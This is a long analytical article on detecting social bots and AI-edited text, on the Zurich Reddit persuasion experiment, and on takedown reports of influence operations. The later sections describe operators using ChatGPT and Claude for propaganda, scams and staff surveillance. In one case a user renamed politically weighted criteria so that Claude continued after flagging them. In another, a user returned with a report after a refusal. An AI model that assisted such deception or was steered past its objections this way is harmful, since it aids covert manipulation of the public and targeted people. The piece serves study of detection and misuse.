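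The two studies also disagree about which scores vary most. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that bots' scores were more volatile than humans'. Ng and colleagues found the opposite among accounts that were not cyborgs, and suggested that bots have clearly defined features because somebody built them on purpose. A simpler explanation is that their sorting method restricts accounts that are always labelled bots to scores between 0.7 and 1, while accounts that are always labelled human can have any score below 0.7.

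The audit also found that Botometer's AUC was 0.85 for all accounts together, compared with the 0.94 its makers had reported for their own data. The AUC was 0.93 for telling bots from US politicians but only 0.77 for German ones. Because precision depends on how common bots are, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots. At the 0.76 cut-off, 59% of flagged accounts were bots, and the detector missed about 80% of the bots. When German politicians were the only humans in the sample, only 24% of flagged accounts were bots, and the detector missed about 90% of the bots.

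Botometer's makers objected that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who scored above 0.76 and found one such case, a woman whose Facebook posts also appeared automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted, so their high scores more likely came from a lack of data than from automation. Her account would be a cyborg under the 2010 definition, so neither "bot" nor "human" would be a correct label for it.

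A new version of Botometer came out in 2020 and performed better overall, but Rauchfleisch and Kaiser expected the problems with other languages and with changes over time to persist. They also advised against comparing score distributions between groups instead of using a cut-off, an approach that Yang and colleagues later recommended. In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's tests, datasets with the same share of bots had differently shaped distributions. A researcher who found higher scores among one party's followers could not be sure that the party had more bots, since the followers might tweet less or write in another language. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser suggested checking accounts by hand instead, including every account the detector classifies as a bot if the aim is to count bots.

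### Simple rules that match complex detectors

Detectors tend to do very well in their developers' tests and worse elsewhere. Hays and colleagues traced much of this gap to the labelled datasets. They examined widely used Twitter datasets, which had appeared in at least 58 papers, and looked for the simplest rules that would separate bots from humans.

On one popular dataset from 2017, the best detector was a deep neural network with almost perfect results. Hays and colleagues classified 98% of the accounts correctly with a single yes-or-no question, and found a second question that worked about as well. One of the two questions worked because of how the dataset's creators had found their human accounts, which came from research on natural disasters and had all tweeted the word "earthquake". A detector could therefore do well on this dataset by recognising people who talk about earthquakes,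 which would not help on the rest of Twitter. On another dataset, a handful of questions gave 91% accuracy.

Hays and colleagues trained more complex models on one dataset and tested them on the rest, and the models did poorly. They still did poorly after training on every dataset except the one in the test. If the earlier results meant that bots were easy to recognise, whatever a detector learned from one collection should have worked on the others. Hays and colleagues concluded that the detectors had mostly learned how each set of researchers had gathered and labelled accounts.

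Even among bots of a single type, such as spam bots or fake followers, simple rules were enough to identify which dataset a bot came from. That should be difficult if the datasets were all fair samples of that type. Treating each type separately may therefore not solve the problem, as some developers had hoped it would.

Studies of elections and misinformation, some published in *Science* and *Nature*, have used detectors to separate bots from people before the main analysis. If the detector's errors depend on topic or language, a difference between "bots" and "humans" in such a study may partly reflect what the accounts talk about.

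Hays and colleagues note that neither "bot" nor "human" may suit semi-automated accounts or those of institutions such as companies and universities, and that some datasets leave out accounts on which raters disagreed. A detector can therefore score close to 100% on a benchmark with few of the accounts that are hardest to label. Hays and colleagues accepted the existing labels because nobody had better ones, so their results show that detectors transfer poorly between datasets but cannot show how many of the labels are wrong.

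### Accounts that use language models

Many older detectors relied partly on how bots wrote. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) summarises the standard argument for why this no longer works, which is that repetitive wording and awkward grammar came from the templates and small models operators used before capable language models became cheap, not from automation itself.

The paper's evidence comes mainly from phishing, fraudulent messages that try to obtain passwords or money. Brissett and Wall (2025) found that detectors trained on human-written phishing messages lost accuracy on versions written by language models, and in an experiment by Wang (2025), 99% of machine-generated messages got past companies' filters. These results support the argument about text, but they are weaker evidence about account detectors, which can also use an account's past behaviour and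 connections. Methods based on the network of accounts should lose less accuracy, because a language model cannot easily change who follows whom.

*TRACE-Bot* (2026) cites tests on social media in which accounts driven by language models notably reduced the performance of leading detectors. It attributes the drop to the detectors' assumptions that an account's behaviour stays stable and that bots use less varied language than people. Both assumptions also fail for many cyborg accounts, because a person's contributions make the language and timing more varied. A detector that adapts to language models by looking for machine-written text would flag people who write with a chatbot but post by hand, although their accounts are not automated.

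Developers have also built language models into the detectors. According to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), detectors that combine language models with images, timing and networks have raised F1 scores by up to 9 percentage points on TwiBot-22, a large Twitter benchmark. However, TwiBot-22 predates ChatGPT and contains mostly older kinds of bots, so a higher score on it does not show that a detector can identify current bots.

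Researchers still use old benchmarks partly because new data is hard to get. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (Rodič, 2025) reviewed 49 publications, in which Twitter was the platform of choice. Much of this work depended on free access to Twitter's data, which the platform ended in 2023. Daily scores for thousands of accounts, like those in the 2019 audit, require repeated requests to the platform. The label-flip method is more demanding because it needs each account's posts over a long period. Ng and colleagues named dependence on Twitter's data as a limitation and noted that too short a record would show no flips. To repeat either study on today's accounts, researchers would have to pay for the data or get the platform's cooperation.

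Existing datasets also shrink as users delete their accounts or make them private. By 2019, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser could score only 2,161 of the 2,573 accounts in the dataset from Botometer's makers, which was then about two years old. Hays and colleagues left out two datasets that existed only as lists of account numbers, because it was too late to collect the accounts again. The accounts that disappear are unlikely to be random, as platforms suspend bots more often than people. In the cyborg study's comparison, Twitter had suspended 77% to 89% of the bots within a year, and about 20% of the humans.

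### What a benchmark can measure

A shared benchmark lets researchers compare detectors on the same accounts, and it can expose serious faults. The audit of Botometer showed this convincingly because the detector missed most self-declared bots at a common cut-off. Those bots were easy cases, so Botometer will probably do no better with bots that pretend to be people.

Good results are harder to interpret, because a detector can succeed by recognising a spam campaign whose accounts are in both the training data and the test data. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* warns that bot benchmarks are particularly sensitive to this kind of leakage, which can also arise when the two sets overlap in time. Testing on a dataset from a different team, as Hays and colleagues did, is a stricter check. Comparing a complex detector with a one-question rule is another, since the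 extra complexity adds little if the detector barely beats the rule.

Even a clean benchmark measures a detector's accuracy only on accounts like those it contains. To know how well a detector works on a platform today, researchers would need a random sample of current accounts, with labels based on evidence the detector does not use. For mixed accounts, the labels would need to record who or what filled each of the five roles. Researchers who build their own test accounts, as Grimme and colleagues did, have this information from the start, and volunteers could supply it by keeping a log. Operators of deceptive accounts, such as the lobbying firm, would not volunteer, so examples of these accounts would have to come from cases that platforms or outside investigators have already solved.

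## Experiments with co-written text and with people as judges

Text detectors judge an account's words, not its behaviour. In principle they should work on the lobbying firm's invented teacher, because a model wrote all of that account's posts. But most people who write with a model do not have it write everything. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the messages about writing asked the model to change the user's own text.

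### How text detectors work

Many detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is. This measure, called perplexity, is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that occur. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, so these detectors treat a low value as a sign of machine writing. Other detectors are classifiers that learn from labelled examples of human and machine text, much as account detectors learn from labelled accounts. Watermark detectors look for a hidden pattern that a developer has built into a model's choice of words, so they work only on text from models that have a watermark.

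People can write predictable prose too. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors flagged an average of 61.3% as AI-generated, although people had written all of them. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so AI editing made the detectors more likely to classify the essays as human. Those detectors are now old. Schnell also describes a study in which Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from one graduate admission exam. The detectors were nearly perfect and did not disadvantage non-native speakers. As with account detectors, good results on one collection are weak evidence of how well a detector will work on another.

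Co-writing makes the task harder still, because the person's contribution dilutes whatever evidence the model leaves behind.

### A limit on detection

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on how well any detector can tell human text from machine text. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources, which is the largest difference, across all sets of texts, in their probabilities of producing a text in the set. TV is 0 if both sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

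The texts that a detector flags are one such set. The share of machine texts it flags (the true-positive rate, TPR) can therefore exceed the share of human texts it flags (the false-positive rate, FPR) by no more than TV:

TPR ≤ FPR + TV.

The AUC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR for every threshold. Taking the highest TPR allowed at each FPR, with a maximum of 1, and adding up the area gives

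AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

Suppose the total variation distance (TV) between a person's sentences and a model's is 0.8, and someone mixes the two at random so that a quarter of the sentences come from the model. If *H* and *M* are the probabilities that the person and the model would produce a given sentence, its probability in the mixed text is ¾*H* + ¼*M*. This differs from *H* by ¼(*M* − *H*), so the TV between mixed and human text is a quarter of 0.8, or 0.2. The table shows how this limits the best possible detector when it judges one randomly drawn sentence.

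| Share of sentences from the model | TV from human text | Highest possible AUC | Most it can flag with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 81% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.82 | 41% |
| 25% | 0.20 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.58 | 9% |

The text in which the model wrote a quarter of the sentences is much further from pure machine text (a TV of 0.6) than from human text, so there are good statistical reasons for a detector with only two labels to classify it as human.

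The 0.8 is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true value for ordinary prose. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models improve, and found that larger versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, came closer to human text on a simplified measure. More recent evidence suggests that whole documents are still far apart. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) distinguished human-written from AI-generated documents with over 90% accuracy using 14 simple features of style. With equal numbers of each, that accuracy requires a TV of at least 0.8. Accuracy fell to 79% for the most human-like of the eight models, which still requires a TV of almost 0.6.

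### When more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector rarely has to judge a single sentence. If it has many samples drawn independently from the same source, TV between the two possible collections approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, provided the sources differ at all. In their formula, the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so a fall in TV from 0.8 to 0.2 requires about 16 times as many. If five sentences were enough to recognise a model's own writing, recognising the text with a quarter of its sentences from the model would take about 80.

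Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea. When a simple classifier judged two texts from the same source together instead of one, its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. Schnell points out that this doesn't contradict the original bound, because the bound describes what a detector can learn from a given amount of evidence, and the second text added evidence.

The paper's motivating example is a Twitter account, and collecting more posts works well for the lobbying firm, whose model wrote all 600 of its posts. It can also work for a mixed account if the model's share stays about the same, because a steady mixture is a single source that differs from the person writing alone. It does not help with a single short comment, since there is nothing more to collect. It also does not apply directly to someone who writes one post alone, has a model draft the next and asks for a grammar check on the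 third, because those posts do not come from one source.

The detector also needs a baseline for the person's unaided writing. Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human prose, because schoolchildren, lawyers and people writing in a second language all write differently. With enough posts, a detector could distinguish almost anyone from the average writer. More posts would then strengthen the evidence that the style is unusual, but they wouldn't show that a model is the reason. A large sample of the same person's earlier writing would help, but an invented persona, such as a fake teacher, has none.

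### Experiments with polished text

The calculation above assumes that each sentence has one author. Thai and colleagues call such text heterogeneous. They call mixed text homogeneous when a person and a model both contributed to every sentence and no boundary separates their contributions, as when a model paraphrases a paragraph that a person wrote. Most editing produces homogeneous text, so researchers have had to study it by experiment.

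Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, started with 300 texts that people had written before language models were in wide use. They asked five models to polish each text in 11 ways, four described in words (from "extremely minor" to "major") and seven as a percentage of words to change (from 1% to 75%). They discarded versions whose meaning had drifted too far and tested 12 detectors on the remaining 14,413. They set each detector's threshold to give the best accuracy on pure human and pure machine text. At those thresholds, most detectors flagged 1% to 8% of the unpolished human texts.

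GLTR, a detector based on word predictability, flagged 6.8% of the original texts and 40.9% of the versions to which GPT-4o had made extremely minor changes. Whether the extra flags are mistakes depends on the rule being enforced, since a teacher who bans all AI help might welcome them. But many detectors also failed to distinguish light polishing from heavy polishing, which would be a fault under almost any rule. One classifier flagged 47.7% of texts with minor polishing and 52.0% of those with major polishing. Another detector flagged 10.1% of texts after a request to change 1% of the words, and 9.6% after a request to change 75%.

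The highest rates call for some caution. The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged 42.6% and 64.7% of texts after researchers asked Llama 2 7B, a small older model, for "extremely minor" polishing. But Llama 2 seems to have been bad at following the request. Only 744 of its 1,200 versions in the four verbal categories passed the check on meaning, compared with 1,152 of GPT-4o's. Some of the "minor" edits that remained were probably larger than requested.

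Results also vary with the detector. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), GPT-4o correctly recognised 99.2% of unpolished articles. Its accuracy barely changed after most models had polished 10% of the text, but for articles polished by Llama 3 70B it fell to 95.3%, and to 87.0% when 25% of the text was polished. Claude Sonnet 4, also used as a detector, lost almost half its accuracy on articles polished by the same Llama model.

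Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in their OpAI-Bench paper that documents half rewritten by a model were often harder to judge than those with the fewest or the most rewritten sentences, so detection did not get steadily easier as the model did more of the work. They started with 15,722 human documents and produced eight successive revisions of each, in which a model had rewritten between 15% and 100% of the sentences, and they recorded every edit. When Claude Haiku looked for the edited sentences in student essays, for example, its F1 score was 65.5% with 40% of sentences edited, 52.7% with half edited and 69.7% with 60% edited.

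That dip may have little to do with the even split. Each revision used a different kind of edit, and the model compressed sentences only in the version where it edited half of them. Compression may be hard to spot, perhaps because it mostly removes words and adds few. The researchers acknowledge that compression and the even split coincide. Their results do show that the share of edited text is a poor guide to how detectable it is, but testing the effect of an even split would require the same kind of edit at every level.

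Shan and colleagues found a more basic reason why detectors struggle with edited text, which is that models change the statistics of a text differently when they edit it than when they generate it. They had three models edit 1,000 human documents with 31 instructions, and analysed 273,420 of the results. Text that models generated from scratch had a more even spread of words (higher entropy) and a more varied vocabulary than human text, whereas edited text had a less even spread than the originals and only slightly more variety. The clearest sign of editing was a change in lexical density (the proportion of words that carry content), which had mattered little for generated text. A detector trained to recognise generated text therefore relies on the wrong signs when applied to edited text, and lowering its threshold would not fix that.

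### Is a degree of editing a better category?

Thai and colleagues built EditLens to estimate how much a model has changed a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. They took human texts from before 2022, had models edit them using instructions from a set of 303, and measured how much each edited version differed from its original. One of their measures compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They trained a language model to predict this difference from the edited version alone, since a teacher or moderator rarely has the original.

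As a check on the embedding distances, three people with long exposure to AI writing compared pairs of AI-edited texts and chose the more heavily edited one in each pair. Agreement among the three people and the embedding measure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. People who know AI writing well therefore agree only moderately about which text a model has edited more.

EditLens did much better than detectors built around the two-way label. It correctly sorted 90.2% of texts into human, edited and generated, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero and 73.0% for Pangram. Most of the difference came from edited texts, where its F1 score was 87%, against 51% for GPTZero and 43% for Pangram. Its average F1 score fell from 90% to 87% on emails, which were missing from its training data, and to 85% on text from an unfamiliar model. The results may somewhat overstate its advantage, because several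 of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells detectors, and the edited texts in the main test were made the same way as those in the training data.

Edits also move the score in sensible directions. One AI edit raised it by an average of 0.38 on human text but lowered it by only 0.05 on AI-written text. When human experts edited AI text, the score fell in 89% of cases. For a school that allows proofreading but not ghostwriting, a score like this is more useful than a label that treats both as "AI".

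A single number still doesn't show how a model contributed. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) splits it into the share of words that a model affected (*Q*) and the average size of those changes (*M*), so that the total is *S* = *QM*. The total is 0.2 if a model makes small changes to 80% of the words, with an average size of 0.25, and also if it completely replaces 20% of the words and leaves the rest alone. The small changes may come from a grammar check, while the replaced words may be a new argument in the middle of someone's essay.

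Their detector estimates both parts word by word. It ranked an edited word above an unedited one 88.5% of the time, but was much less reliable at estimating how much a particular word had changed (a correlation of 0.38). Its training labels leave out deletions, because a deleted word has no place in the finished text. One of the two measures behind EditLens likewise counts a text as unchanged if the model only removed parts of it. A model that cut every sentence favourable to the bus service from the teacher's posts could change their message completely and leave little for either method to measure.

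It also matters who wrote a text first and who then edited it. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) separates a text's creator from its editor, which gives four classes: human text, human text that a model polished, machine text, and machine text that a person altered to seem human. Polished human text and altered machine text could have similar editing scores, though a teacher would probably judge them very differently.

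Researchers who start with degrees of AI use often turn them back into categories. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) divides each book into short stretches of text and counts the share that Pangram labels as anything other than human-written. Books with no such stretches count as free of AI text, those with up to 25% as "light" and the rest as "substantial". This measures how widely AI text is spread through a book. A novelist who had a model lightly polish every page could end up in the "substantial" group, while one who had it write one whole chapter out of twenty could count as "light". *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the pages that AI search engines cite, returned to two labels by reclassifying the 17 texts that Pangram had called mixed, 14 as AI and three as human.

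Even a detailed score can be hard to interpret when a text has several layers of human and AI writing. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram rated a published article 93% human, though the article openly quoted long passages from ChatGPT. Some of those passages fell in sections that Pangram had labelled human with high confidence. In another trial, unchanged sentences moved from one category to another when the text around them changed. These single cases do not give an error rate, but they are a reason not to accuse someone on the basis of one highlighted sentence.

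A degree of editing describes how a text got its wording better than "bot" or "human" does. Of the five roles, it covers only part of composing, and it doesn't measure who owned the account, set the aim or approved the result. The invented nurse's post would probably score high because a model drafted it, but so might an honest letter that someone wrote in Polish and had a model translate. A troll who types every lie by hand should score close to zero.

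### People and software against adaptive bots

If software struggles with such cases, people might do better. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) compared people with software, using data from a five-day experiment on DartPost, a working social network built for research. The network had 225 accounts for participants recruited online and 80 for bots. The bots belonged to four influence campaigns, on subjects such as a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food. The software controlling them used reinforcement learning, which means it learned by trial and error which actions earned rewards. It earned rewards for gaining followers and changing opinions, and lost them when the site's automatic detector suspended a bot.

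At the end of each day, participants named accounts they suspected of being bots, without learning whether they were right. Only 86 of the 225 took an active part. They did not improve over the five days, and nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. Of the accounts that only one person reported, 47% were bots, compared with 63% of those that two people reported.

The researchers combined the reports, giving more weight to participants who had been more accurate. They compared the result with several AI detectors trained on older datasets, both before and after further training on accounts from the experiment. The table gives the results after the further training. "Late fusion" means a weighted average of the different sources' scores.

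| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, weighted by accuracy | 0.672 | 0.513 | 0.582 |
| Best single AI model (Llama 70B) | 0.709 | 0.793 | 0.749 |
| AI models together, late fusion | 0.831 | 0.675 | 0.745 |
| People and AI models, late fusion | 0.871 | 0.675 | 0.761 |

Before the extra training, the people's F1 score equalled that of BotBuster, one of the better detectors, and their precision was higher than any detector's. The highest F1 score at that stage, 0.678, came from a detector that had labelled every account a bot. Doing so can produce a good score only where about half the accounts being judged are bots.

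La Gatta and colleagues conclude that people and AI together do better than either alone, and recommend that platforms combine them. The evidence for adding people to a group of AI models is weak. The published figures imply that late fusion caught 54 bots both with and without people, and that adding people reduced the number of wrongly flagged participants from 11 to 8. The paper reports a higher F1 score, 0.801, for another combined method, "meta voting", but the stated precision (0.741) and recall (0.746) give an F1 of only about 0.74, slightly below that of the best single model.

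The paper reports that people were 64.5% accurate on all 305 accounts, but that figure fits a set of 166, consisting of the 80 bots and the 86 active participants. Their accuracy on all 305 would be about 80%, compared with 74% for calling every account human. The smaller set also makes people's reports look more precise than they would be on a real platform. If 5% of accounts were bots and people judged them equally well, only about one in ten of the accounts they flagged would be a bot.

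People and AI detectors agreed about individual accounts hardly more often than chance would predict, so they were probably responding to different evidence, which supports using both. But the experiment could not test how either handles mixed accounts, because it classed each account as a participant's or a bot's, and a participant who had a chatbot write every post would have counted as human.

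### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Participants on DartPost knew to look for bots, but members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, had no such warning. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies there from dozens of accounts to measure whether the replies changed people's minds. According to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, the researchers posted more than 1,700 comments on the forum, which had 3.8 million members.

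404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that some of the accounts used invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

People had a part in every comment posted by the accounts that news reports called bots. The researchers owned the accounts and set the aim, and a model wrote the replies. The blogger Simon Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes the explanation that researchers reviewed the comments before posting "to ensure no harmful or unethical content was published". A human was therefore fully in the loop, but approval protects readers only from what the approver considers a problem. The review let through a false claim to be a trauma counsellor, presumably because such claims were part of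 the design.

There is no sign that the forum exposed the experiment while it was running. The moderators learned of it when the researchers told them, which Ho (2025) reports was a "disclosure step" in the study, and Reddit said that it had not known. Individual readers may still have had doubts about particular comments, as most of the people who faced the echoborg did. But having doubts about a comment is not the same as identifying a model as its writer, much less a university as the operator of dozens of accounts.

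The result that attracted most attention, reported in the headline of PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, was that the AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than people's. That figure deserves little weight. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published, so other researchers cannot check how the comparison worked. The invented identities also make the figure hard to interpret, because readers may have been persuaded more by a supposed survivor's experience than by the model's arguments.

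The moderators announced the experiment in late April 2025 and called it "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. Reddit removed the accounts, and its chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. The university began investigating how the researchers had conducted the study. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its decision to approve the project but said the principal investigator had received a warning.

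## What takedown reports show about the division of work between people and models

The Zurich researchers eventually told the forum's moderators what they had done, but propagandists and scammers rarely do. Much of what outsiders know about their methods therefore comes from takedown reports, in which a company describes an operation it found and removed. Social media platforms have published such reports for years. AI developers have published them since 2024, and theirs give more detail about which tasks people gave to a model and which they did themselves.

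### What AI developers and platforms can see

A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network on X and Telegram, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), six of them appeared on six different X accounts, none with a declared connection to Rybar.

X could see six apparently unrelated accounts and six differently worded posts. OpenAI could see that one person had requested all the texts at once, but it could not confirm how the texts got from the chat to the accounts. The accounts also seem to have posted material that did not come from OpenAI's models.

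Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar limit. Anthropic can watch users of its model Claude plan a campaign, choose targets and write material, often before anything is public. It can't see what happens once the operation goes live, so its investigators turn to public posts, data from other companies and news reports to find out.

Users explain to the model what they want, so a developer has its best evidence about directing and composing. A platform has its best evidence about executing, and its login records can help show who owns an account. Approving often happens where neither company can see it, such as in a meeting, and a developer may learn of it only if someone mentions it in a prompt.

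Operators can also split the work among several models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that in the cases OpenAI had found, operators typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out the plan. A model with a minor role in one company's records may therefore have been used alongside a competitor's model that did far more.

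### The model as assistant

Anthropic banned four accounts whose users produced material for Russian state media. One user was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who had Claude turn local news, polling data and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. A contractor supervised by a Sputnik presenter and producer used Claude to write Spanish articles for Latin American readers. An employee of a state-owned outlet used it for headlines, screen captions and voiceover scripts, at least one of which went on air.

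Anthropic compares Claude's job to that of a sub-editor, who cuts and polishes other people's copy. The outlets already had editors, sources and audiences, and Claude let each staff member produce more. People also overruled Claude, as when it marked claims as unverified and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

A bot detector would have found little wrong with Sputnik's own channels, which are openly Russian and have human staff. Labeling them "human" would be fair, but the label would not show that a model helped with the writing or that the sourcing was deceptive. The former editor's stories ran in several outlets, which made one source look like independent confirmation. The contractor's articles also went to a Telegram channel that posed as independent and local.

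In Kenya, a single operator decided on the message before the model wrote anything. The operator gave Claude a topic, talking points and hashtags, and asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. In some sessions the operator already had drafts, and Claude only made them sound more natural. The operator used the same template to advertise Kenyan shops, which suggests a marketing business that also did political work.

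Anthropic concluded that the model's main value was volume and the appearance of authenticity. It did not establish who or what published the tweets, but it mentions fake accounts and a local practice of paying influencers, so people may have posted some of them by hand. It would be wrong to label a paid influencer a bot, but the label "human" would hide the fact that dozens of apparent citizens were repeating one operator's talking points.

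### The model as office clerk

In some of the largest operations, operators used the model mainly to write for their superiors. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes Chinese propagandists who used ChatGPT to write posts and comments, as well as performance reviews of that work.

In a later case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement mostly asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on "cyber special operations", which were covert campaigns against foreign governments and critics of the Communist Party. OpenAI inferred from the reports that the campaigns involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. According to one report, 300 people worked on such campaigns in the user's province alone. The teams also used AI for monitoring, translation and writing posts, apparently with Chinese models that they ran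 themselves. The posts that OpenAI traced did not appear to come from its own models.

In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, but the model refused. At the end of the month the user returned with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked for help with the wording. OpenAI then found one of the report's hashtags on several sites, along with memes about Takaichi, but few people had looked at them.

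A platform that found one of these accounts might have labelled it a bot because it was linked to many similar accounts, or human because an employee was typing. Neither label would have shown that the employee worked for the police.

The reports also described attempts to use platforms' enforcement against real people. The user claimed that colleagues had filed thousands of complaints about the dissident Hui Bo and set up dozens of accounts that copied his. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but by late November 2025 X had restricted the dissident's account, and a search for his name brought up impostors. Somebody seems to have been trying to cause a false positive, which developers usually treat as an accident.

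The Russian operation that OpenAI named "Dark Clark" relied even more on people. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes its Social Research Center, which claimed to study India's relations with Latin America. Russian operators appear to have controlled the centre through an invented person, Mia Clark. They hired local researchers in her name, paid their salaries and directed their work, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026). The centre published more than 60 articles, and much of their content appears to have been the employees' own research. OpenAI found no sign that the employees knew they were working for Russians.

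The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content. Exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online.

A perfect text detector would have correctly classified the researchers' own articles as human-written. The researchers could also have passed any test of whether they were real people, and truthfully sworn that they wrote every word. But readers needed to know who was paying for the research, and the researchers had been misled about that themselves. In Goffman's terms, the researchers were the authors and whoever was paying them was the principal.

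About six weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had described a similar-looking front. The banned accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Lautman reports that the institute published copied research and put researchers' names on articles they had not written. The other front also hid a Russian operation behind a research body, but it had real authors.

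Clerical work can also give a model influence over staff. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking user who ran daily output for Radio Lengo Songo, a local radio station in the Central African Republic. Claude drafted scripts from the user's talking points and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The user then had Claude score employees' articles and recommend which staff to keep or dismiss. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the user gave the criteria neutral names and continued.

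At this station, people did the writing, the model assessed them, and the user made the final decision. This differs from the usual picture of a human in the loop, in which a person checks a machine's work. The five roles don't quite capture this arrangement, because a score isn't part of any single broadcast, yet an employee who has seen a colleague dismissed for a low one will probably write differently afterward.

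### People and a model in one conversation

In the scam that OpenAI called "Date Bait", the work changed hands while the victim was still talking. The scammers, very likely based in Cambodia, ran advertisements for an invented dating service aimed at young men in Indonesia. The conversation then went through several stages:

1. An AI chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman and relationship the man wanted, and sent him to Telegram.
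2. On Telegram, the receptionist persona continued the conversation. Behind it were human operators using ChatGPT, together with automated replies.
3. The receptionist handed him to a "mentor", who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to pay for a series of tasks.
4. The scammers invented further fees to extract one last large payment, then blocked him.

If a victim had asked whether he was talking to a person, the correct answer would have depended on when he asked. At the start, "bot" would have been accurate, but he would not have learned that staff were waiting on Telegram. "Human" would have been a better description of the mentor, although a model helped word the messages. Victims made most of their payments after people had joined in, so a check confirming that a person was present would not have protected them.

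The same network used ChatGPT for writing and for translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. It also used the model to produce daily reports on each victim, the staff assigned to him and the estimated size of his final payment.

Anthropic describes a case closer to an echoborg, a person who speaks a machine's words. A China-based user who knew no Arabic tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and advised the user during the conversations. Unlike the woman in Corti and Gillespie's experiment, this user chose the targets and set the aim. A recipient could have correctly believed that they were dealing with a human and still wrongly assumed that the person spoke Arabic.

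### The model as decision-maker

Some operators let a model choose actions as well as words. Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial influence service that ran about 100 personas on X and Facebook. Claude wrote material for them and decided when each persona would comment on, like or share a real user's post, based on the persona's assigned political views.

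"Bot" fits these accounts well, since a model selected the actions and software carried them out. But calling them bots would have left out the clients, who decided what the personas were for. The label also covers much simpler programs, such as those that repost everything with a certain hashtag. A moderator who expected that kind of bot might not have suspected an account that ignored most posts and replied aptly to a few.

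A Bangladeshi fake-news operation was closer to fully automatic, yet left the model less to decide. Anthropic traced it to one person using 29 Claude accounts. A custom program requested a fixed batch of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions each time. Further steps turned the text into audio and video, and a second script queued the videos on YouTube well in advance. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, about what 100 batches would produce.

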